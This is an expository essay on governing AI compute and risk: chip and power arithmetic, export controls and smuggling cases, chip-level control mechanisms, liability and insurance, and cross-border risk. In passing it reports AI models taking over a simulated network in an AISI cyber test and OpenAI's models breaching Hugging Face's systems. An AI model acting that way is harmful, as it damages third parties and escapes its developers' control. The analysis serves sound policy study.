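Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. If a run needs C operations, each chip performs r useful operations a second and the run lasts t seconds, the number of chips is

N = C / (r × t)

We assume r is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). We also assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which covers the chip and its share of the server, network and cooling.

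| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Same power in American homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | about 29,000 | 40 megawatts | about 33,000 |
| 10²⁴ operations | about 290 | 0.4 megawatts | about 330 |

Heim and colleagues give the size of the larger run as an example of a regulatory threshold. It needs a purpose-built hall, a substation and rows of cooling equipment, and the electricity company knows about it before it starts. The smaller run needs about 36 ordinary eight-chip servers, which could fit in one room of an existing data centre, where their 0.4 megawatts would add little to the electricity bill. Some dangerous models might need even less. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Fewer than 30 chips could do that in the same period.

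A study of a Chinese site shows how much outsiders can learn about a large data centre. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI bought high-resolution satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The analysts counted the cooling units on each roof, estimated how much heat they could remove, and used that to calculate the electrical power of the computers inside. One of the three zones had so few cooling towers that they ruled out dense AI servers there. Blurred fan blades in one image and what looked like water vapour in another suggested that buildings were running. The analysts estimated a total of 286 megawatts for four buildings. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks, the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and of the backup generators (230 megawatts),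 which are close enough to make the estimate believable.

The number of chips was harder to estimate because they can't be seen from space. The analysts worked out how many the three working buildings held from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. Their estimate was about 113,000 chips, equal in performance to 81,000 H100s, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

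Compute at this scale is clearly detectable, though Huawei had announced the campus and was not trying to hide it. The number of chips is harder to establish. The estimate of 81,000 has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even with 36,000 chips, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days, so the estimate is good enough to show that the site could train a large model, but not to show whether chips have gone missing. The larger run needs only 29,000 chips, and the low end of the range is 45,000 below the central estimate, so Huawei could lend enough chips for the whole run to a secret project elsewhere without moving the total outside the range. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant. Satellite images of a data centre offer no comparable precision, so an agreement that limited chips would need a register of them or inspectors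 in the building.

Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot learn this without a scheme requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers. A data centre's operator can tell more than a satellite can. According to Heim and colleagues, chips that serve a model to the public need constant Internet traffic, whereas chips used for training mostly read data stored on site.

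A "significant quantity" of compute would also be harder to define than one of plutonium. It has to include time, because 2,900 chips running for 1,000 days can do the same work as 29,000 running for 100 days. The owner can also reuse the chips after a training run. And the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1980.

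Single chips are easier to quantify. American export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. TPP alone has not been enough. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the government had to tighten its first limits after a year, partly because designers such as Nvidia were selling products engineered to fall just below them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, adds a limit on the speed of a chip's memory and requires an independent American laboratory to test samples before export. These checks can be applied to a shipment of chips but have no equivalent for an algorithm.

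### Withholding chips

The US effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in October 2022, is the largest test of excludability so far. The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), suspended for a year a rule that covered affiliates of blacklisted companies. The January 2026 rule then opened a legal route for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for China, but they now consider each application on its merits. Applicants must show, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders.

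Smugglers meanwhile found ways around the rules. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. In the alleged scheme, described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui gave manufacturers papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence, and freight companies then sent the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. He pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *California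 tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of the newer B300.

If each of the 27 servers held the usual eight chips, the order came to 216 chips at about $35,000 each, three-quarters of what the smaller run in the worked example needs. At that price, $300 million buys roughly 8,500 chips, less than a third of what the larger run needs, and $1 billion buys almost enough. The estimate is rough, since Lui's shipments also included older A100s. But if the charges in the Super Micro case are true, one scheme moved enough chips for a run that regulators give special attention.

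A heavy object is easy to notice, but not necessarily easy to control. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has said that there is no evidence of chip smuggling, and once pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit into a backpack. But the alleged smugglers used freight companies and false paperwork, so a customs officer who noticed such a shipment would still have to know that the address on the label was false.

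Detection was also slow. The last shipments in the Lui case were in 2024, and the indictment came at the end of September 2026, at least 21 months later. Investigators may have known before the indictment, but the gap appears long enough for six 100-day training runs. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within one month.

Smuggling was nevertheless a smaller source of chips for China than licensed exports. HeadTopics reports that licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show the administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about a hundred times the estimate for Lui, and enough for some 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes such sales,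 calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The policy is weak evidence that chips are impossible to withhold, because the government did not try to withhold most of these chips.

A customer can also use a chip without holding it. Companies in Singapore and elsewhere bought Nvidia chips legally and rented out the computing power over the Internet, including to Chinese developers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses this for large amounts. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide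 more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

At the speed assumed above, 750 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for the smaller run without a licence, but the larger run would take more than ten years. This makes the threshold sensible for controlling frontier models but useless for controlling small, specialised ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep evidence of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and that chips already installed abroad come under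 the rule if their use changes. Although chips are physical objects, enforcement depends on these records, and so on whether a data centre abroad can trace the owner of a shell company.

### Few suppliers and an imperfect substitute

These controls have had an effect mainly because the supply chain is as concentrated as Sastry and colleagues claim. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. ASML does not ship these machines to China. China's main substitute for Nvidia's chips comes from Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number produced, and conclude that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

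One cause of the shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory of this kind as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Another cause is manufacturing. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's commentary by Heffernan, cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 26 per cent of the chips from Huawei's manufacturer work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

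Chinese companies can still run AI models on fewer and slower chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported that month in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for these chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Some developers no longer wait for Western chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China examines how Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, could have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips are even 60 per cent as fast as an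 H100, the cluster could complete the larger training run in 100 days.

Whether compute has a substitute therefore depends on who is withholding it from whom. The United States acting alone can make training slower and more expensive for China but cannot prevent it. A start-up or a criminal group has fewer alternatives, because Huawei's chips also come from a single company, and the Chinese government can tell that company whom to supply. Washington and Beijing together control nearly the whole supply of chips, which they could withhold from a third party if both wanted to. Each year of export controls gives China a further reason to build up its own supply, which would give it a substitute for the chips being withheld.

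### What escapes control of chips

The most serious gap is the trained model. Making it requires chips, but the result is a file. Even Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive, and a thief can copy it without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put certain model weights under export control. The government never enforced this part either, and the November 2026 rule removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In any case, such a rule could protect only weights that a developer wants to keep private.

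Better algorithms have a slower effect. At the central rate given earlier for falling training requirements, a level of performance that takes 29,000 chips today would take 290 in about four and a half years, moving it from the first row of the table to the second. Heim and colleagues reply that this matters less if the danger comes from being ahead. As long as more compute still produces a better model, the most capable models will come from the few organisations with the most chips, which remain visible. This reply holds for risks that depend on having the best model, such as one country gaining a military lead, but not for risks with a fixed threshold. A model skilled enough to help someone make a pathogen will still be skilled enough after better models exist.

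A developer can also add capability after the main training run, when a threshold based on training compute no longer applies. Users get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, giving it tools, or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces. With 100 billion parameters in use at a time, the smaller cluster could produce about five trillion tokens with the 10²⁴ operations it performs in 100 days. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training, but a tenth of that output would still be about 500 billion tokens. A group that could never have trained a leading model could therefore use 290 chips, which would probably go unnoticed, to get a lot of work out of a copied one.

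Finally, a developer can spread one run over many sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a Chinese research network linking 40 cities claims 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the figure is weak evidence about training a frontier model, in which chips must constantly exchange results. If it could be done, splitting the larger run across 40 sites would put about 725 chips and one megawatt at each. No site would stand out in a satellite image, and each would fall just under the American threshold of 750 chips. This is presumably why the November 2026 rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres". A run on this scale also sends a great deal of traffic between sites, which can be evidence of it, but an outside inspector would need the network operator's help to see that traffic.

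### Building control into the chip

People can sometimes make a technology easier to control than it was at first. The IAEA worked out its inspection criteria between 1988 and 1995, and only in 1997 adopted the model protocol that extended its work from checking what states declare to looking for what they leave out. Advocates of governing compute argue that engineers could make chips easier to control by designing them to report on their use or to limit it.

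A location check is the simplest example. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within t milliseconds means the chip is at most 100t kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. Such a check could have exposed the shipments that Lui is accused of sending on from Malaysia. It would not show what the chip was computing or for whom, so it would not help control remote rental.

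*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) collects several designs that go further, for a "Compute Pause Button". A cap would stop a chip from contributing to a run above a set number of operations. With offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which the owner would have to renew. A fixed-set design would let a chip exchange data at high speed with only a small group of others, so that it could run a model but not join a cluster of 29,000 chips. A global register would record who owns each chip and where it is. Sastry and colleagues describe another scheme, in which several parties hold parts of a digital key and must agree before a very large run can start.

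Most of these mechanisms are a long way from use. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some ideas were in pilot projects and others still needed fundamental research, and Heim and colleagues said that no chips with limited networking existed. Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that not all the mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that require changes to hardware. They have reason to be optimistic, since one of them founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. A register needs no new hardware and is the closest to use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

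Features in new chips also don't affect old ones. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year and every new chip carried a location check from 2028, unchecked chips would provide only an eighth of the total by the start of 2031. But their number would have fallen only as owners scrapped them, and they could still support many training runs, given that 900,000 chips were licensed for China in half a year. A state determined to cheat could also spend years extracting the keys from chips in its own laboratories.

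Controls on computing hardware create risks even if the engineering works. Someone could misuse a device that can switch off a data centre, and a register of who computes what would be valuable to spies and competitors. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and reserve such controls for harms too large to be remedied by punishment afterwards. That restriction is wise, but it would leave the run of 290 chips uncontrolled.

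An assessor should therefore record a reporting feature as a condition, not as a fact about the technology. For AI in December 2026, a defensible entry would be that governments can find the sites capable of training a frontier model, can only roughly count the chips there without access, and can withhold new chips from most buyers if the United States and China both choose to. For models that have already been published, the entry for control is "No".

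## Judging how broad the security risks are

The choice of governance model depends on the scale of a technology's security risks, because no control stops everything and some failures do far more harm than others. A government can tolerate a few smuggled copies of a faulty accounting program, but not a few smuggled kilograms of plutonium. Vermeer's table records only whether a technology has security risks, although Vermeer adds that the risks of spreading encryption are probably smaller in scale than those people now fear from AI.

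The breadth of a risk depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it could reach, whether it crosses borders, and whether the victims had any dealings with the developer. These factors vary separately. A ski lift collapse may kill people, but the victims are few, are all in one country, and have all bought tickets from the operator. Spam reaches hundreds of millions of people in every country, none of whom has dealt with the sender, but most of them lose only a few seconds.

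Whether people deal with the developer matters because customers can protect themselves in ways that strangers can't, such as reading reviews, demanding a warranty or buying elsewhere. For example, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), cites a study which found that 19 of 20 popular apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures specialise in simulating the undressing of women. The women in the pictures didn't choose the app and can't put pressure on its maker by refusing to buy it, so the market gives the maker little reason to consider them.

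Market-based governance can be enough when the victims are customers or can at least identify and sue whoever harmed them, when the company and its insurers can pay for the whole loss, and when one country's courts can reach everyone involved. Broader harms don't meet these conditions, so a public authority has to do some of the governing.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying makes them careful. Under regulation, an authority lays down precautions in advance. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four tests for choosing between them:

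- whether the private party or the authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the party could pay for the harm in full;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit;
- what each method costs to administer.

The tests of payment and escape are easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that an accident would do harm h, that the company responsible has assets y, that victims succeed in suing it with probability q, and that a precaution lowers the yearly chance of the accident by Δp. On average the precaution saves society Δp × h a year, but it saves the company only

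q × Δp × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Take a precaution that costs $2 million a year and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

| Situation | Company's expected saving per year | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full, and victims always succeed in suing | $5 million | Yes |
| Victims always succeed, but it has only $100 million | $0.5 million | No |
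| It can pay in full, but victims succeed 3 times in 10 | $1.5 million | No |

In every row, society would gain $5 million a year from the precaution. A court could correct for the missing lawsuits by raising the damages to h/q, here about $3.3 billion, which would bring the company's expected saving back to $5 million. But this remedy works only for companies that can pay damages that large.

AI developers usually know more than outsiders about what their models can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, after a few days of internal testing, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Outsiders learned this from OpenAI. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, AISI has access to major American models before their release, which narrows the gap. Governments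 know more about who is planning attacks and how weapons programmes work, and much of that is secret. A developer can therefore estimate the harm from a malfunction better than the harm from deliberate misuse.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect everyone all the time. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this case for using lawsuits against very unlikely events, but also warns that lawsuits fail when companies are too poor to pay. Both points apply to a rare catastrophe, since it is unlikely but could cause more damage than a company can pay for. Ability to pay should then decide the choice, because saving on administration isn't worthwhile if companies have almost no reason to be careful.

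Shavell found it broadly sensible that existing practice leaves ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulates large hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and companies can escape paying for the harm they cause. The regulator can set a moderate minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits can push better-informed companies to exceed it.

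### What insurance adds and where it stops

Insurance can make up for a lack of assets. If the company with $100 million had to carry $1 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, and the company would take the precaution to get the discount. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise the premium would be the same either way, and the company could be careless at the insurer's expense. The cover also usually has to be compulsory, because nine-tenths of it would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so the company has little reason to buy it.

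Insurers can cover only losses that they can estimate and that are unlikely to occur all at once. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, deals with a risk that was hard to insure on both counts. Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole loss. Under the present rules, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $15.5 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about any further losses. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their usual legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to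 prove carelessness.

The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. But compensation for a major accident could far exceed the cap. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would total 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, or more than four times the American limit. Federal regulators also license and inspect every American reactor, so the insurance scheme has never been the public's only protection.

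Several proposals would extend liability and insurance for AI. A report from LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends strict liability (payment without proof of carelessness) for a subset of AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain applications, and wider use of punitive damages for catastrophes too large to insure. Courts would have to award these punitive damages before a catastrophe, since the developer could not pay afterwards. For example, a court might increase the damages for a small accident to reflect the disaster the developer had risked. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the nuclear scheme more closely, proposing strict but limited liability for frontier developers and compulsory insurance.

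An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If six developers had to raise the same $15.5 billion, each would owe about $2.6 billion. A company that spends close to $40 billion a year on computing could probably pay that, but a start-up that publishes open-weight models could not. Several members might also suffer losses at once, because one method of getting round safeguards may work on several companies' models, whereas 95 reactors are unlikely to melt down at the same time.

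### How countries' efforts combine

Courts and compulsory insurance also stop working across borders, or at least become much harder to use. When harm crosses borders, each country's safety depends partly on what the others do. The economists Jack Hirshleifer (*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, 1983) and Scott Barrett (*Why Cooperate?*, 2007) distinguish three ways separate efforts combine. In the table, xᵢ is country i's effort and X is the protection that everyone gets.

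| What counts | Formula | Example | Problem without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Each country pays for its own cuts but gets only a small share of the benefit, so all do too little |
| The single best effort | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid | Often none, if one country gains enough to act alone |
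| The weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating smallpox | One country that cannot or will not act leaves everyone exposed |

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest link with a low-lying island where each owner builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour. If that neighbour is poor, helping them pay for a higher wall will achieve more than requiring them to build one. Smallpox eradication relied on such help, because rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

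The weakest-link formula treats each country's effort as fixed, but lapses also happen by chance. Suppose that a serious lapse in any one of 100 states would harm everybody, and that each state has an independent 1 per cent chance of one in a given year. The chance of at least one lapse is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If half of the 100 states cut their own annual risk of a lapse from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one lapse in a year falls only to about 42 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent, every state would have to cut its risk to about 0.05 per cent, one-twentieth of the original level. Real lapses are not fully independent. If all 100 states relied on the same faulty software, the chance of at least one lapse could be close to 1 per cent, but a failure would then cause lapses in all 100 states in the same year.

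This arithmetic strongly supports common international rules wherever one lapse is enough. It does not apply to every task, even among those that concern the same harm. Vaccine research depends on the single best effort, because one good laboratory can develop a vaccine for the whole world. But screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences depends on the weakest link, because a buyer whom one supplier turns away can try another. An assessor should therefore ask how efforts combine for each task separately.

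### From faulty products to biological misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. These groups describe causes, and each can contain both narrow and broad harms. Malfunctions, for example, range from unreliable answers to humans losing control of AI systems. Sorting three AI harms by breadth groups them differently.

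| | Faulty product | Automated cyberattack | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually lost money, sometimes injury | From a nuisance to the failure of essential services | Possibly mass death |
| People exposed | Customers and those near them | Anyone who relies on the organisation attacked | Potentially everyone |
| Crosses borders | Seldom | Often | Yes, if the disease is contagious |
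| Victims dealt with the developer | Usually | Usually not | No |
| Can liability and insurance suffice? | Often | For some attacks | No |

If an AI bookkeeping program miscalculates its customers' taxes, the developer is well placed to find the error and can pay for the losses, and the customers know whom to sue. Shavell's tests therefore favor liability. The case for liability is weaker if the same company sells a program that recommends drug doses, because patients may never learn that software contributed to their injury.

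For cyberattacks, the most recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with an American security firm. In the test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and has to take administrative control of the research department's systems. The builders did not plant a route for it to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run with the newest model cost $168. In April, AISI had credited Mythos Preview, then the strongest performer in its tests, only with attacking small, weakly defended systems.

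The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, no security team was watching, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems from the start. All 12 runs succeeded, but with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, as warning that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

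The low price matters for breadth as much as the skill does. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts, so attackers need not choose targets carefully, and small organisations can no longer rely on being unattractive targets. Liz Kendall, the British business secretary, wrote in an open letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* that "Attackers go where defences are weakest." One competent team can write a software fix that protects everybody, but each organisation still has to install it, and the NCSC now wants that to happen within hours.

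Liability deals with only some of these attacks. ITPro reports that OpenAI has admitted its own models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face knows whom to sue, and OpenAI can pay. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. To claim compensation, people who depend on the department would have to trace the attacker, who may be abroad and penniless, or prove that a developer was at fault. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and suing a developer will be harder still when the attacker has altered a free copy of its model.

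Evidence on biological misuse is less direct. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, several companies released models in 2025 with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker than showing that the models would help, but it would be indefensible to settle the question by having novices try to make a dangerous pathogen with a model. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the experts' finding that models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot procedures, but that practical barriers leave substantial uncertainty about how much this adds to the real risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a firmer warning from the International Dialogues on AI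 Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that misuse requires.

Liability cannot handle this harm, even if its probability is low. The International Monetary Fund put the world's lost output from Covid-19 through 2024 at nearly $14 trillion, about 900 times the Price-Anderson limit, and no developer or insurer could pay that much. Safeguards therefore have to work beforehand and everywhere. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training by a user might undo it. One developer who skips the filtering, or one user who reverses it, can then undermine everyone else's precautions.

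### Acting while the odds are in dispute

Experts disagree widely about how likely such catastrophes are. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Its *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

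In 2024, Vermeer thought that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones, in which planners could describe the weapons, the exchange and the resulting nuclear winter. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had evidence behind them (*Yoshua Bengio*). Vermeer's criticism now applies much less to cyberattacks, since AISI can describe an attack step by step and estimate its cost. It still applies to some extent to biological misuse. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because a disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year would not occur in about nine decades out of ten.

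People can sometimes agree on a measure without agreeing on the odds. If a measure costs c a year and removes a fraction r of the chance of a harm H, it is worth taking when the yearly probability p satisfies

p > c / (r × H)

Suppose the harm would cost $10 trillion, somewhat less than the pandemic did, and the measure would halve its probability. The superforecasters' estimate, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.03 per cent a year, and the specialists' is about 0.16 per cent.

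| Yearly cost of the measure | Worth taking if the yearly probability exceeds | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | No | Yes |
| $20 billion | 0.4% | No | No |

The dispute affects only the middle row. $10 trillion is far too low for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, and a higher figure would justify more expensive measures under either estimate. Both groups may also be wrong, and the fraction r is usually a guess. But the calculation shows whether it is worth arguing about probability before making a decision.

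When it is unclear how broad a risk is, people choosing a governance model should prefer measures that are easy to reverse and produce evidence, such as testing before release. A company can loosen restrictions on access to a model if the danger turns out to be small, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses would also help, since near misses show how far harm could have spread. The British government is considering such reporting, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects in ITPro's article that the plan has no timetable and might apply only to the victims of incidents, leaving out AI companies.

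The assessment should give a range and a date, such as "one company to several essential services, December 2026". AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into Zero Energy, but Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

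## Finding out whether government or companies lead

The British government can test American AI models before their release because the developers allow it. Otherwise its officials would know much less about the risks described above. Vermeer includes public or private use among the features that should guide the choice of a governance model, but use is only part of the matter. An assessor should establish four things:

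- Who pays for development? A funder can attach conditions to its money, and loses that power once developers can get money elsewhere.
- Who has the expertise? Officials who don't understand a technology can't write detailed rules for it or tell whether anyone is keeping them.
- Who are the main users? A government that buys most of a product can specify how it works. If businesses and households buy most of it, they will resist restrictions that cost them money.
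- Is any of this changing?

Companies may lead in some respects and government in others. Drug companies pay for most of the work of developing a medicine, but the US Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists who can check the results. Government can therefore supervise a privately led industry closely if it has paid for its own expertise.

The Internet and encryption both moved from government to private control in the late twentieth century. The US government planned the transfer of the Internet but fought the transfer of encryption.

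### Giving up the Internet

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the early research, and the government funded test networks through the 1970s. In 1974 the researchers Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basic rules for passing data between separate networks, now called TCP/IP. Vermeer describes the government as a funder and an important first customer for work with a high risk of failure. But the government left the technical decisions to the engineers.

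The engineers set standards through Requests for Comments (RFCs), a numbered series of documents that began in 1969. Someone posts a proposal, anyone can criticise it, and the author revises it until there is rough agreement. To become a full Internet standard, it also needs at least two independently written implementations that work together. No law obliges companies to follow an RFC, but a company that ignores the standards will make equipment that can't connect to anyone else's. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join, has run most of this work since 1986.

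The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the main long-distance network, NSFNET. It told the regional networks connected to NSFNET to find commercial customers, which spread the costs, but it barred purely commercial traffic from NSFNET itself. Companies that wanted to send such traffic across the country needed private long-distance networks, so a market for these networks developed, as NSF had intended. In 1995 NSF stopped funding NSFNET and left the traffic to the private networks.

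The government kept one formal power for two more decades. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and a non-profit organisation, ICANN, had managed its central directory since 1998 under a contract with the Commerce Department. In March 2014 the department said it would let the contract lapse if the companies, engineers and users involved could agree on a plan to replace its role. It ruled out any plan giving the role to another government or an intergovernmental body, and could insist on this because it still controlled the contract. Agreement took two years. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

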